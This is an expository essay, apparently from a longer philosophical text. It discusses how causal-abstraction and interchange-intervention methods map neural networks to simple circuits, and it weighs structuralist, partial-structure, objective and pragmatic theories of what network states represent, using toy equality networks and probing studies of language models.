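A *structure* is a set of objects with one or more relations among them. For example, suppose a red parcel outweighs a green parcel and a blue parcel, and the green parcel outweighs the blue one. The three parcels form a structure with the relation "outweighs". Three hills form another structure with the relation "is higher than", where North Hill is higher than East Hill and West Hill, and East Hill is higher than West Hill.

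An *isomorphism* matches the objects of two structures one to one and preserves the relations in both directions. If we match the red parcel with the North hill, green with East and blue with West, one parcel outweighs another exactly when its hill is higher. Of the six ways to pair the three parcels with the three hills, only this one preserves the order. An isomorphism only has to preserve which objects stand in the relation to which, so weight can correspond to height even though they are different kinds of thing.

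A *homomorphism* may match several objects with one. Suppose we add a yellow parcel that weighs the same as the green one. We can't match four parcels one to one with three hills, but we can match both the green and yellow parcels with East Hill. Whenever one parcel outweighs another, its hill is still higher.

If a structure has an operation such as addition, a homomorphism must preserve that too. Sorting whole numbers into odd and even preserves addition. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which is odd, and an odd number plus an even number is always odd. We get the same answer whether we add and then sort, or sort and then add. Exact transformation places the same kind of condition on causal models, with intervening on the model and running it in place of adding.

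Chalmers required the causal relations among a system's parts to be isomorphic to those of the automaton. Geiger and colleagues replaced this isomorphism with exact transformation, which allows maps that are many-to-one and that leave some states out. Even the small equality network needs this freedom. On binary inputs, h1 and h2 have three possible settings, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but B1 has only two values, so both unequal settings must map to 0. The units g1 to g4 have no counterpart in M. A model fully isomorphic to the network would need a variable for every unit and a value for every activation, and would be as hard to understand as the network itself.

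### Pairs left open

The logician Newton da Costa and two colleagues introduced partial structures in 1986. Da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno later applied them to scientific theories, because scientists rarely know everything about how the objects they study are related. Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, divide the pairs of objects for each relation R into three parts:

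- R₁: pairs that stand in the relation
- R₂: pairs that do not
- R₃: pairs for which this is left open

A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves R₁ and R₂ in both directions. Suppose nobody has compared the green parcel with the blue one, or East Hill with West Hill.

| | First parcel outweighs second | First hill is higher than second |
|---|---|---|
| Known to hold | red, green; red, blue | North, East; North, West |
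| Known to fail | green, red; blue, red | East, North; West, North |
| Open | green, blue; blue, green | East, West; West, East |

The relation also never holds between a parcel or hill and itself. There are now two partial isomorphisms, because red has to match North but green and blue can match East and West in either order.

Suppose a surveyor then finds that East Hill is higher than West Hill. Neither matching is a partial isomorphism any more, because the definition requires a pair that is open on one side to be open on the other. Both are still *partial homomorphisms* from the parcels to the hills, which only requires that whatever is known about the parcels carries over to the hills. A pair may be open for the parcels but settled for the hills. If someone weighs green against blue and green is heavier, only one matching remains.

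Bueno and colleagues connect the three parts with the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy. Hesse distinguished the respects in which two things are alike, those in which they differ, and those that scientists have yet to investigate. The third group can guide further research. For example, the mathematics of Paul Dirac's equation for the electron had parts with no known physical counterpart. Physicists first took them to describe protons, and later positrons.

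### Tested and untested swaps

Interchange interventions can illustrate the definitions of Bueno and colleagues, who wrote about physics. The objects are the sixteen binary inputs of the small equality network. For a chosen part of the network, a base input and a source input are related if copying that part's values from the source run into the base run makes the network output "yes". The circuit M has a corresponding relation, defined by copying B1 instead.

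Before any tests, all 256 combinations of base and source are open for the network. Each test moves one of them into R₁ if the network outputs yes, or into R₂ if it outputs no. M already determines the output for all 256, so a partially tested network can't be partially isomorphic to it in the strict sense. But matching each input with itself gives a partial homomorphism from the network to M as long as every test so far has agreed with M.

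Suppose a researcher thinks that g3 realises B1, and happens to test only the 128 combinations in which base and source agree on B1. Copying g3 then changes nothing, so every test succeeds. The table compares these results with those for h1 and h2, which together do realise B1.

| Part copied | Swaps tested | Agree with M | Disagree | Open | IIA so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g3 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 128 | 100% |
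| g3 | 256 | 160 | 96 | 0 | 62.5% |
| h1 and h2 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 128 | 100% |
| h1 and h2 | 256 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

After 128 tests, both mappings have a perfect score. Da Costa and French call a claim *partially true* if at least one way of filling in the open part would make it true. The other 128 results for g3 can be filled in 2¹²⁸ ways, some of which would make it true that g3 realises B1 and others false, so the claim and its denial are both partially true at this stage.

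Approximate abstraction counts errors, so it can describe a mapping that has failed 96 of 256 tests, but its score doesn't show how many swaps remain untested. A partial homomorphism records which swaps are untested, but a single disagreement with M rules it out, however many other tests succeed.

Lutz (2019), in *Generalizing empirical adequacy II*, criticises partial structures for a related reason. A partial structure can give the exact value of a measured quantity or leave it completely open, but it can't record that the value lies between two limits, as most measurements do. French and Ladyman had applied the approach to an equation for superconductors that includes the density of certain electrons. Lutz points out that they would have to treat this density as known exactly, although physicists estimate it by experiment. The match that Mamak and Miłkowski define in *Meaning from matching*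 (2025) allows for degrees of similarity. It only has to hold for some of the items, and the items can belong to their categories to a greater or lesser degree.

A third way to deal with an imperfect match is to limit it to the inputs on which the match is perfect. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this for a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for the largest set of inputs within which all the swaps succeed.

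A large set isn't always good evidence. For g3 in the equality network, the largest such set has eight of the sixteen inputs, either all those whose first pair matches or all those whose first pair doesn't. B1 has the same value throughout either set, so the swaps succeed without testing anything.

### Newman's objection

A match between structures can also be uninformative for a more general reason, which the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in a reply to Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect, but not in which respect.

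Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this kind of knowledge is almost empty. To say that the world has structure W, without saying anything about the relation involved, is only to say that *some* relation gives it that structure. There always is one, if the world contains the right number of objects:

1. Let W consist of a set D with a relation R, and let B be any collection with as many objects as D.
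2. Choose any one-to-one matching f from D to B.
3. Define a relation S on B by saying that f(x) stands in S to f(y) exactly when x stands in R to y.
4. Then f is an isomorphism, because we defined S to make it one.

If W has several relations, we repeat step 3 for each. If B has too many objects, we can impose W on some of them and ignore the others. For example, we could give three coins the structure of the parcels by listing which coin is to "outweigh" which. So being told only that a collection has structure W tells us only how many objects it contains.

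Newman rejected the reply that S isn't a real relation because it is just a list of pairs. Suppose we want a relation that connects one object with each of three others and holds between no other pairs. We can name the first object *a* and the others α, β and γ. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is then a real relation with the right structure, though a trivial one. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that the world has structure W under some *important* relation, and we can't judge whether a relation is important if we know only which objects it connects.

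Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity, which holds between events that are next to each other in space and time. The claim that the world has structure W under that relation is then substantial. But Russell would have to give up the view that we know only structure, and explain why we can't know other things directly as well.

### Fixing the relation first

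Researchers who study neural networks can do what Newman recommends. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible relations between base and source inputs. If a researcher could choose one after seeing M's predictions, sixteen bricks would match M as well as any network does. But once she has specified which units to copy, the network determines which relation holds. If M predicted that relation, she has learned something about the network.

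She loses this advantage if she can choose the operation afterwards. In the network with a four-state layer, for example, we chose the results of twelve of the sixteen swaps by deciding which states the new codes stood for, and we could have produced any of 2¹², or 4,096, relations. The theorem about unrestricted recodings is therefore close to Newman's, although the recodings must be consistent with the network's ordinary outputs, while Newman's construction is unconstrained.

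Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that a claim of isomorphism has no meaning until someone specifies which relations are to be preserved. For instance, whole numbers and positive fractions can be matched one to one, but not while preserving their usual order, because there is another fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. We could invent a matching order for the fractions, but nobody would take this as evidence about the usual one. Isaac also thinks we need some reason to expect a match, such as a mechanism that produces it. In a camera, the mechanism is light traveling in straight lines from the scene to the film.

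Researchers don't have to know the relations fully at the start. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. As Isaac tells it, they knew that the wiring from the eye carried some structure of the scene to these cells, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to moving edges at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to search for these features, much as DAS searches for a rotation, but they had decided in advance what would count as a response.

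### Objections to resemblance

A researcher who offers M as a model of a network uses M to represent the network. On the simplest structuralist view, M represents the network because the two have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out several standard objections to this view.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance is symmetric but representation usually isn't. If M is isomorphic to a network, the network is isomorphic to M, but the network isn't a model of M. Some structuralists therefore prefer homomorphisms, which may exist in only one direction. This avoids the symmetry problem, but everything is still homomorphic to itself, and few things represent themselves.

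Resemblance is also too easy to find. A swinging pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, but a model of the pendulum isn't automatically about the circuit. Bernhard Riemann studied curved geometries long before Einstein used them to describe space and time, but he didn't discover general relativity. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example from neural networks. Language models tend to have similar activations for the names of similar colours, so the activations partly mirror the relations among the colours. This may be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else that better explains the model's behaviour.

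A further objection is that, on the simple view, a model can't misrepresent its target. The researcher who thought that g3 realises B1 was wrong about the network. But if a model represents only what it matches, her model didn't represent the network, so it can't have misrepresented it. Mauricio Suárez raised this objection in a 2003 paper also called *Scientific representation*. He distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents. Scientists may use an isomorphism to draw conclusions about a system even if the isomorphism isn't what makes their model represent it.

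Many structuralists now accept much of this. They say that a model represents a system because someone uses it that way and proposes that the two match. The user chooses the system and decides that the model represents it, not the other way around. If the proposed match fails, the model still represents that system, but inaccurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that isomorphism then has a smaller role, as a standard of accuracy or a style of representation.

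That smaller role is enough for judging mappings. We already know which network M is supposed to describe, so the objections about symmetry and error don't affect whether the description is correct. The ease of finding a match does matter, because a standard is poor if almost any mapping can meet it.

Partial isomorphism makes this problem worse. Every isomorphism is also a partial isomorphism, so there are at least as many partial ones, and Bueno and colleagues admit that there are generally more. They reply that most of these matches are inappropriate and that scientists rule them out using considerations such as simplicity. They add that what counts as appropriate is pragmatic and "depends on certain aims and expectations".

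### Disagreements that more tests would settle

It is determinate whether the tested swaps agree with M and how many swaps remain untested. But a partial match depends on the tests as well as on the network. The match between g3 and B1 lasts only until someone tries one of the 96 swaps that fail. That test doesn't change the network, so we can't treat a partial match as a lasting fact about the network.

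Keeping track of the open part is still useful because it helps show whether a disagreement comes from a lack of tests. If one researcher maps B1 to g3 and another maps it to h1 and h2, both may be right about every swap they have tried, and they can settle the matter by running more. But when the two researchers with the six-object network allowed flexible maps, both procedures passed almost all of the tests, and there is little reason to expect more swaps of the same kind to favour either one. They need a reason to restrict the maps before they can choose between their accounts.

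## Objective and pragmatic accounts of structural representation

One possible reason to restrict the maps is that only some states of a network represent things. Geiger and colleagues mention that an investigator might allow only operations on states with a meaning, such as "those two faces have the same expression". The restriction would be objective if there were a fact, independent of anyone's interests, about which states mean what, but philosophers also disagree about whether there is such a fact.

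### Realising a variable and representing a property

In the small equality network, h3 and h4 together realise B2, the variable that records whether the second pair matches. Suppose x3 and x4 come from a camera and record whether each of two faces is smiling (1) or frowning (0). We might then say that h3 and h4 represent whether the faces have the same expression. If an electrician connects the same inputs to two light switches instead, h3 and h4 still realise B2, but they now concern switches rather than faces. The mapping from the network to M is the same in both cases, so a correct mapping doesn't settle what a state represents.

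Philosophers call the state that represents something the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two uses of the word "representation". A vehicle represents something *functionally* when it helps the system that contains it do something. A scientific model represents its target *relationally*, as M represents the network for a researcher.

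In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues later adopted: *information*, *use* and possible *misrepresentation*. Units h3 and h4 meet all three. On binary inputs, they are equal exactly when the two faces have the same expression. The network uses this information, since copying their values from one run to another changes its answer whenever M predicts a change. They can also misrepresent the faces. Suppose both faces are smiling and the first pair matches, so the right answer is yes. If a researcher sets h3 to 1, the later layers treat the faces as different, y rises to 0.01 and the network answers no.

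Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age that the tree doesn't use. To test for use, Harding removes the information from the state and checks whether the system does its task worse. Harding includes the misrepresentation condition because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT can represent a noun as a verb.

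*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also drops Harding's misrepresentation condition, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. In Harding's defence, we can't call an output a failure until we know what the system is supposed to do. A state can also meet the conditions in many tasks, which would restore much of the generality. Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory and doesn't offer them as a definition.

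But Harding lets the researcher define the task by choosing a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. This gives the researcher some say in what a state represents, which objective accounts are meant to avoid.

### When a system exploits a match

B2 has only two values, so its vehicle has little structure that could correspond to anything. A *structural representation* is more like a map. Artiga (2026) defines it, roughly, as a mechanism that performs a task by using a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and some target domain.

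The standard example is the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains *place cells*. Each fires mainly when the rat is in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Place cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is resting or planning, and in several models of route planning, the rat finds the shortest way to food by running through such sequences.

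Since matches are easy to find, as Newman showed, this one doesn't yet make the cells a map. On objective accounts, the rat must also *exploit* it. Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of what this involves, which comes to four requirements:

1. Some relation among the vehicles mirrors a relation in the world. In the rat, joint firing mirrors nearness.
2. Later processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades.
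3. The relation in the world matters to the system's task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but asteroids don't help to explain how the frog catches flies.
4. The system's success depends on how good the match is.

A thermostat shows how a match can fail this test. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, and its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17, so the order of the shapes matches the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat still works as well as before, as long as each shape switches the heating correctly. Since the thermostat doesn't use the order of the shapes, the strip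 is only a detector. By contrast, if we scrambled the relations among a rat's place cells, its planned routes should no longer lead to the food.

### The match or the vehicle

A critic may object that the vehicle does all the work. To change what the rat does, an experimenter has to change its brain cells, and can ignore any resemblance between the cells and the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this explains the rat's behaviour but not its success. Suppose the food is at the end of either the left or the right arm of a maze:

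| | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Rat's map puts food on the left | finds it | misses it |
| Rat's map puts food on the right | misses it | finds it |

If we know only the rat's map, we can predict which way the rat will turn but not whether it will eat. Changing the map from left to right helps the rat in one maze and harms it in the other. To predict success in both mazes, we need to know whether the map matches the maze. On Woodward's interventionist account, this match is therefore a cause of success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski regard this as a firmly realist view of representation.

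In an example this small, "the map puts food on the left" hardly means more than "the rat turns left", so it isn't surprising that the match predicts success. The claim has more content for a large map, because experimenters can measure the cells' joint firing and the distances in the maze separately, before the rat sets off. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict that distorting the relations between the cells would reduce the rat's success in proportion to the distortion. They expect this to hold only within limits, since a map as detailed as the maze itself would take too long to use.

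Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie had already given structural resemblance a larger role in 2004. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, reads them as saying that a network's whole space of activation patterns resembles the domain it has learned to categorise, and that this resemblance gives the patterns their content. O'Brien and Opie wanted to explain how content can have effects. If content depends on the structure of its vehicle, and that structure drives later processing, then content can affect that processing.

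### Function and history

The requirements for exploiting a match refer to a task and to success at it, but a thermostat or a frog can't report its task. On Shea's account, history fixes the task. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or maintain the behaviour that produces it, whether through natural selection, the survival of the individual, or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at any small black thing that flies past, and they kept this habit because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. By this standard, a frog that swallows a flying pellet has failed.

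Flies and nutritious objects fit this history equally well, so it may not determine whether the frog represents flies or food. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that accounts based on function still haven't solved such problems, even in simple cases. A defender can reply that the history at least rules out black specks and asteroids, and that the content of the frog's representation may not be precise enough to distinguish flies from food.

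Shea's appeal to history implies that two identical networks can differ in what their states represent. Suppose someone trained one network to compare faces, and a random number generator happened to produce the same weights for another. Every intervention would have the same result in both, but only the trained network has a history that gives its states a function. Function would still be objective, just as whether a mark in the sand is a footprint depends on how it got there and not on who is looking at it. But if Shea is right, interventions on a network can't by themselves settle what its states represent.

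### Content as something we find useful

Pragmatic accounts start from the explanations people give. Frances Egan treats talk of content as a gloss on an explanation that doesn't need it. According to Facchin, she thinks the only match that helps explain the system is between the vehicles and the mathematical function it computes. In the equality network, h3 + h4 is the distance between two numbers, and we can explain every output in those terms, whether the numbers come from faces or from switches. Saying that h3 and h4 represent sameness of expression explains why someone who wants to compare faces would buy the network, but it adds nothing to the account of how the network works.

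The best reply to Egan again appeals to the network's success. The distance between two numbers explains why the network outputs "yes", but we have to mention the faces to explain why that output is correct. Egan's defenders can accept this and add that asking about faces was our choice.

Bas van Fraassen and Mauricio Suárez developed their views for scientific models, which clearly have users. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, describes how they differ. Van Fraassen still relies on a match between structures, but context and users' judgement help determine whether a model represents its target. Suárez doesn't require any particular relation between the model and its target. On his kind of account, representation depends on the practices by which a scientific community justifies its conclusions about the target.

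The main argument for pragmatic accounts is that scientists learn from models that barely resemble their targets. Duede mentions a model physicists have used for fluid flow, in which time advances in discrete steps and everything happens on a two-dimensional grid. It gives useful results about large-scale flow, although real fluids have no grid. A supporter of objective accounts can reply that the model works because its large-scale patterns resemble those of real fluids.

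The version of this view that Kieval takes from Kareem Khalifa and colleagues (2022) is quite demanding, so it does not let scientists represent anything with anything. Researchers have to derive the conclusion from the model, interpret its parts in light of what they know about the target, and show that this interpretation bears on their question. They also have to justify their measurements and make sure that nothing else undermines the conclusion.

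A brain has no scientist inside it to use its representations. Kieval suggests that a neural network is itself the user of its learned representations, because people can't picture spaces with so many dimensions. "Use" then has to mean something like later processing, which is also what Shea and Harding mean by it.

Pesonen similarly extends to minds the *inferentialist* view that something represents a target if it lets its user draw conclusions about the target that are good enough for some purpose. It need not be accurate or structurally similar to the target. He grants that minds, unlike scientists, can't stipulate what their models are about, so he proposes that adaptive learning selects mental models that support useful conclusions about the current situation. This is close to Shea's view, except that for Pesonen learning selects for usefulness, whether or not there is a resemblance.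 Usefulness can arguably require some structural similarity, since a rat can't pick the shorter of any two routes unless something in its brain preserves the order of their lengths. But like the internal model principles mentioned earlier, this guarantees only a match under some mapping.

*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* recommends asking what the word "representation" lets neuroscientists do, rather than what representation is. The firing of place cells correlates with both an animal's location and the direction in which it is about to turn, yet neuroscientists say that the cells represent location. Singling out location lets them connect place cells with other cells that track distance and direction, and so model how the brain navigates. The paper calls this approach methodological nominalism. It allows that representation may be a real property, but denies that we need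 a theory of that property to understand neuroscientists' explanations.

This fits the way neuroscientists work, since they rarely define the term. A realist will still ask why talking about location is more helpful than talking about turning, and will suspect that the rat exploits only one of the two matches. The nominalist can answer that the brain's causal structure alone explains the difference.

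### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's view lies between the objective and pragmatic accounts. Geiger and colleagues quote his 1978 remark that a vehicle's content "is and must be a function of its function in the system". In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

His example is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, some of which have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. We can instead state the short rule for the bars and then record the exceptions, which takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10 per cent are wrong and 730 if 25 per cent are wrong. If half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and there is no pattern left.

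Whether a description saves bits is a fact about the picture that doesn't depend on anyone having looked at it. But two people may describe the same picture differently, one with a simple rule and many exceptions, the other with a complicated rule and few exceptions. Dennett thinks that both patterns can be real, and that each person may choose between them based on how they weigh effort against error. If contents are patterns of this kind, it is objective whether "these units represent sameness of expression" helps us predict the network, but there may be no single correct list of contents.

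Realists may object that this makes content depend on what predictors find convenient. Dennett could answer that the pattern is convenient for any predictor, not just us, because anyone who overlooked it would need far more information to make the same predictions.

### Colours and capitals in a language model

Language models that learn only from text are a difficult case for both camps. The match between activations and colours mentioned earlier comes from a 2021 study of BERT and two similar models by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues. Williams reports that they compared the activations for colour words with CIELAB, which places colours in a three-dimensional space, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia.

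Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude from such work that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They consider informational, causal, structural and selection-based theories of representation, and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. They use findings about colour and direction to support the structural condition, and count training as a process of selection.

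Williams thinks more evidence is needed, because the match with colours could be a by-product of a match with the statistics of text. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so those statistics also reflect the relations among colours. Karkada and colleagues explained the loop of months in much the same way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* makes the same distinction by requiring a system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a space built from such statistics.

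Researchers must first show that the model responds to relations between its activations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) found some evidence of this when they studied how a model answers questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model seemed to get from Poland to Warsaw by adding a particular vector to the activations. When Merullo and colleagues added the same vector in runs about other countries, it tended to turn China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

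This doesn't automatically apply to colours. Shea distinguishes a structural representation from an ordered range of states, such as the heights of mercury in a thermometer. If a model answers a question about violet using only its state for "violet", the nearness of its state for "purple" may make no difference.

Showing that success depends on the match with the world is harder, because we first have to decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model goes on answering "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word in human text. Following Shea, Williams uses the model's training to decide what counts as success. Ordinary pre-training rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. Many models then go through a further stage in which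 people rate their answers, and if the raters prefer true answers, truth helps to shape the model's behaviour.

A common reason for scepticism, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, is that this stage only teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear. Williams can reply that a frog, too, learns about flies only through black specks. If raters prefer an answer because it is true, its truth helps explain why the model now gives such answers.

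Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model exploits the match between its activations and the facts or the match between its activations and the statistics of text. In text, "Australia" probably appears near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra", so the statistics of these words differ from the facts about capitals. Researchers could adjust the activations at one layer to fit either the facts or the statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more. They would measure this by the accuracy of its text predictions if the model had only pre-training, and by the truthfulness of its answers if it was trained on ratings. Fitting the facts could help more even by the first measure, because the most likely word after "the capital of Australia is" is presumably "Canberra".

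Yida Chen and four colleagues did part of this in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they moved the activations for a city away from the values that a probe associated with its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams points out that the team didn't test a rival match between the activations and word statistics. The team also scored the models' answers by whether the answers were true, although neither model had learned from human ratings.

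Researchers may not always be able to separate a network's match to the facts from its match to the statistics of text. Those statistics could include which words follow whole sentences, and these agree with the facts about capitals far better than simple word counts do. The more closely the statistics agree with the facts, the less an experiment can show about which of the two the network matches.

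Pragmatists can use the same results without deciding what the model really represents. On Egan's view, the layers do arithmetic on vectors, and we call one direction "longitude" because we are interested in places. A methodological nominalist would keep the name as long as it leads to experiments like Chen's. A historian might use the activations to estimate where a lost town lay. The activations would be a map for her in Duede's relational sense, provided she had good reason to trust them, whether or not the model used the information.

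### Four things with one name

Some of the disagreement may arise because philosophers use "structural representation" for different things. Facchin finds four:

| Conception | What mirrors the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | the parts of a single vehicle | a map of Europe |
| Structural simulation | the steps of a computation | a program that keeps track of a shop's stock |
| Structural space | the range of states a vehicle can be in | the heights of mercury in a thermometer |
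| Structural dynamics | the order and timing of states | a garage-door sensor that switches on when something is in the way |

These conceptions also differ in purpose. Structural maps are mostly meant to explain why a state is a representation at all, while structural spaces are mostly meant to explain why it represents one thing and not another. Facchin thinks philosophers who argue about whether detectors are structural representations often have different conceptions in mind. In language models, the layout of colours is a structural space, while the arithmetic on capitals is more like a simulation, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Artiga goes further and doubts that the concept of structural representation, on any interpretation, can do what recent philosophers want from it.

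Marcin Miłkowski suggested to Facchin that the four are varieties of a single kind, since each involves a structural match. But such matches are so easy to find that sharing one gives the four little in common. A more practical reply is that a claim about a particular network doesn't need a general theory, as long as the researcher specifies the vehicles, the relation among them and the task.

### What sets the task

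Both camps hold that a match is not enough for representation, and both consider how someone or something uses the match. They can also accept the same experimental results. For example, if moving the activations for Tokyo makes a model name the wrong country, Egan and Shea can both accept that finding.

They also have the same problem of deciding which maps to allow. In the six-object network, her intermediate results and his are equally meaningful, since all of them concern which pairs match. We can't choose between them by testing which the network uses, because under flexible maps the swaps change the answers as expected under both procedures. We have to decide what can count as a vehicle before we can test whether later layers use it. Geiger and colleagues face this problem with the circuit M*, where no set of states can be the vehicle for "the first pair matches", so they have to say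 that the vehicle is an operation on the circuit.

Objective and pragmatic accounts disagree about what determines a model's task. Suppose again that Poland has moved its capital and the model still answers "Warsaw". Both sides can agree about the activations, the training and the new capital. For Shea and Williams, the way the model was trained determines whether it has made a mistake about Poland or a correct prediction about text. For a pragmatist, that depends on whether we wanted to know about Poland or about what people write.

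## Whether interpretability claims depend on the chosen model

As a made-up example, suppose someone trains a network on the hierarchical equality task, where each input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. There are ten shapes and ten facial expressions, which gives 100 ordered pairs of each and 10,000 inputs. The network answers correctly unless one face is smiling and the other is smirking, because it treats those two expressions as the same. Two of the 100 pairs of faces combine a smile with a smirk, so the network gets 200 inputs wrong.

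In circuit M, the variable B2 is 1 when the two faces have the same expression and 0 otherwise. When a researcher copies the part of the network that seems to realise B2 from one run to another, the network gives the answer M predicts unless the source run has a smile and a smirk. If she draws the inputs evenly, M's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 98 per cent. Circuit N is the same as M except that its B2 is also 1 for a smile next to a smirk, and N's IIA is 100 per cent.

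The table shows what happens when the input is two squares, a smile and a smirk.

| | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | | no |
| Circuit M | 0 | no |
| Circuit N | 1 | yes |
| Network | as if 1 | yes |

If the network implements M imperfectly, its intermediate state misrepresents the faces as having the same expression. If it implements N, the same state means "the same expression, or a smile and a smirk", which is true of these faces. The final answer is wrong either way, because the correct answer is no. But only someone who prefers M can say that the intermediate state is also wrong about the faces, and M fits the network less well than N does.

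### An error needs a standard

This is the problem about misrepresentation, mentioned earlier, that Geiger and colleagues raise for their own account of implementation. Step by step, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An intermediate state gets its content from its role in the computation that the network implements.
2. Strictly speaking, a network implements only models that fit it exactly.
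3. Whatever mistakes a network makes, someone can write a model that includes them and fits exactly.
4. If that model fixes the content, the network's intermediate states are never wrong when it runs normally.
5. They can therefore be wrong only if a less accurate model fixes the content instead.

The argument applies only to normal runs, because a researcher can always make a state misrepresent something by overwriting it, even in a network that fits M exactly. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, in which one can redescribe any mistake about flies as a correct report of "a fly or a black speck".

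If we measure simplicity by description length, as with the sorting and counting maps, M's mistakes add to its length, and after about 40 swaps N has the shorter description. Beyond that point, a researcher can prefer M for its simplicity only by counting the length of the circuit alone.

Geiger and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that a general habit of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. It may, but M won't always predict best. Suppose the researcher adds an eleventh expression, a grin. M and N both predict that the network will tell a grin from a smile. If it doesn't, the network may be comparing only the mouths. A circuit that compares mouths would predict this mistake, and it would fit the original results as well as N if the smile and the smirk were the only two of the ten expressions with the same mouth. On that account, the network correctly represents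 the mouths as the same, so there is no misrepresentation.

Learning gives a better reason to prefer M. Geiger and colleagues, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner, point out that the larger system around a network may treat a wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. M would then describe the ideal that these corrections move the network towards. Suppose further training reduces the network's error rate on smile-and-smirk inputs from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. Someone who prefers N can say that the network implemented N and later came to implement something closer to M, without ever misrepresenting a face. That account is consistent, but it does not explain why the network changed in this direction.

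This reason doesn't depend on the researcher's taste. If the people who labelled the training data had marked smiles and smirks as the same, training would have pulled the network towards N, whatever the researcher thought of smirks. This reason is limited, though, because most networks stop learning before people use them, and after that the pull towards M exists only in the network's history or in its engineers' plans. So a claim of misrepresentation needs a model that someone has chosen for reasons other than fit, but some of those reasons can be facts about how the network was trained.

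### Explanations inside the network

A realist would say that we discover which of M and N is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network which generalises to new data has learned some of the structure in its training data, and that this internal structure is already an implicit explanation of what the network does. They call the idealised form of this explanation the *ur-explanation*, and hold that the interpretability researcher's job is to extract it.

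On this view, we can ask how closely any proposed explanation matches the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the network's over some range of inputs. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, which a lookup table could also give.

The definition doesn't say which mappings are allowed or how close the match must be. M gives values such as "B2 is 1", not activations, so we have to choose a mapping before we can compare it with a layer. If we allow every invertible recoding, competing models will match too. The result also depends on the tolerance. Both M and N are faithful to the network that confuses smiles with smirks if the tolerance is 2 per cent, but only N is if there is no tolerance.

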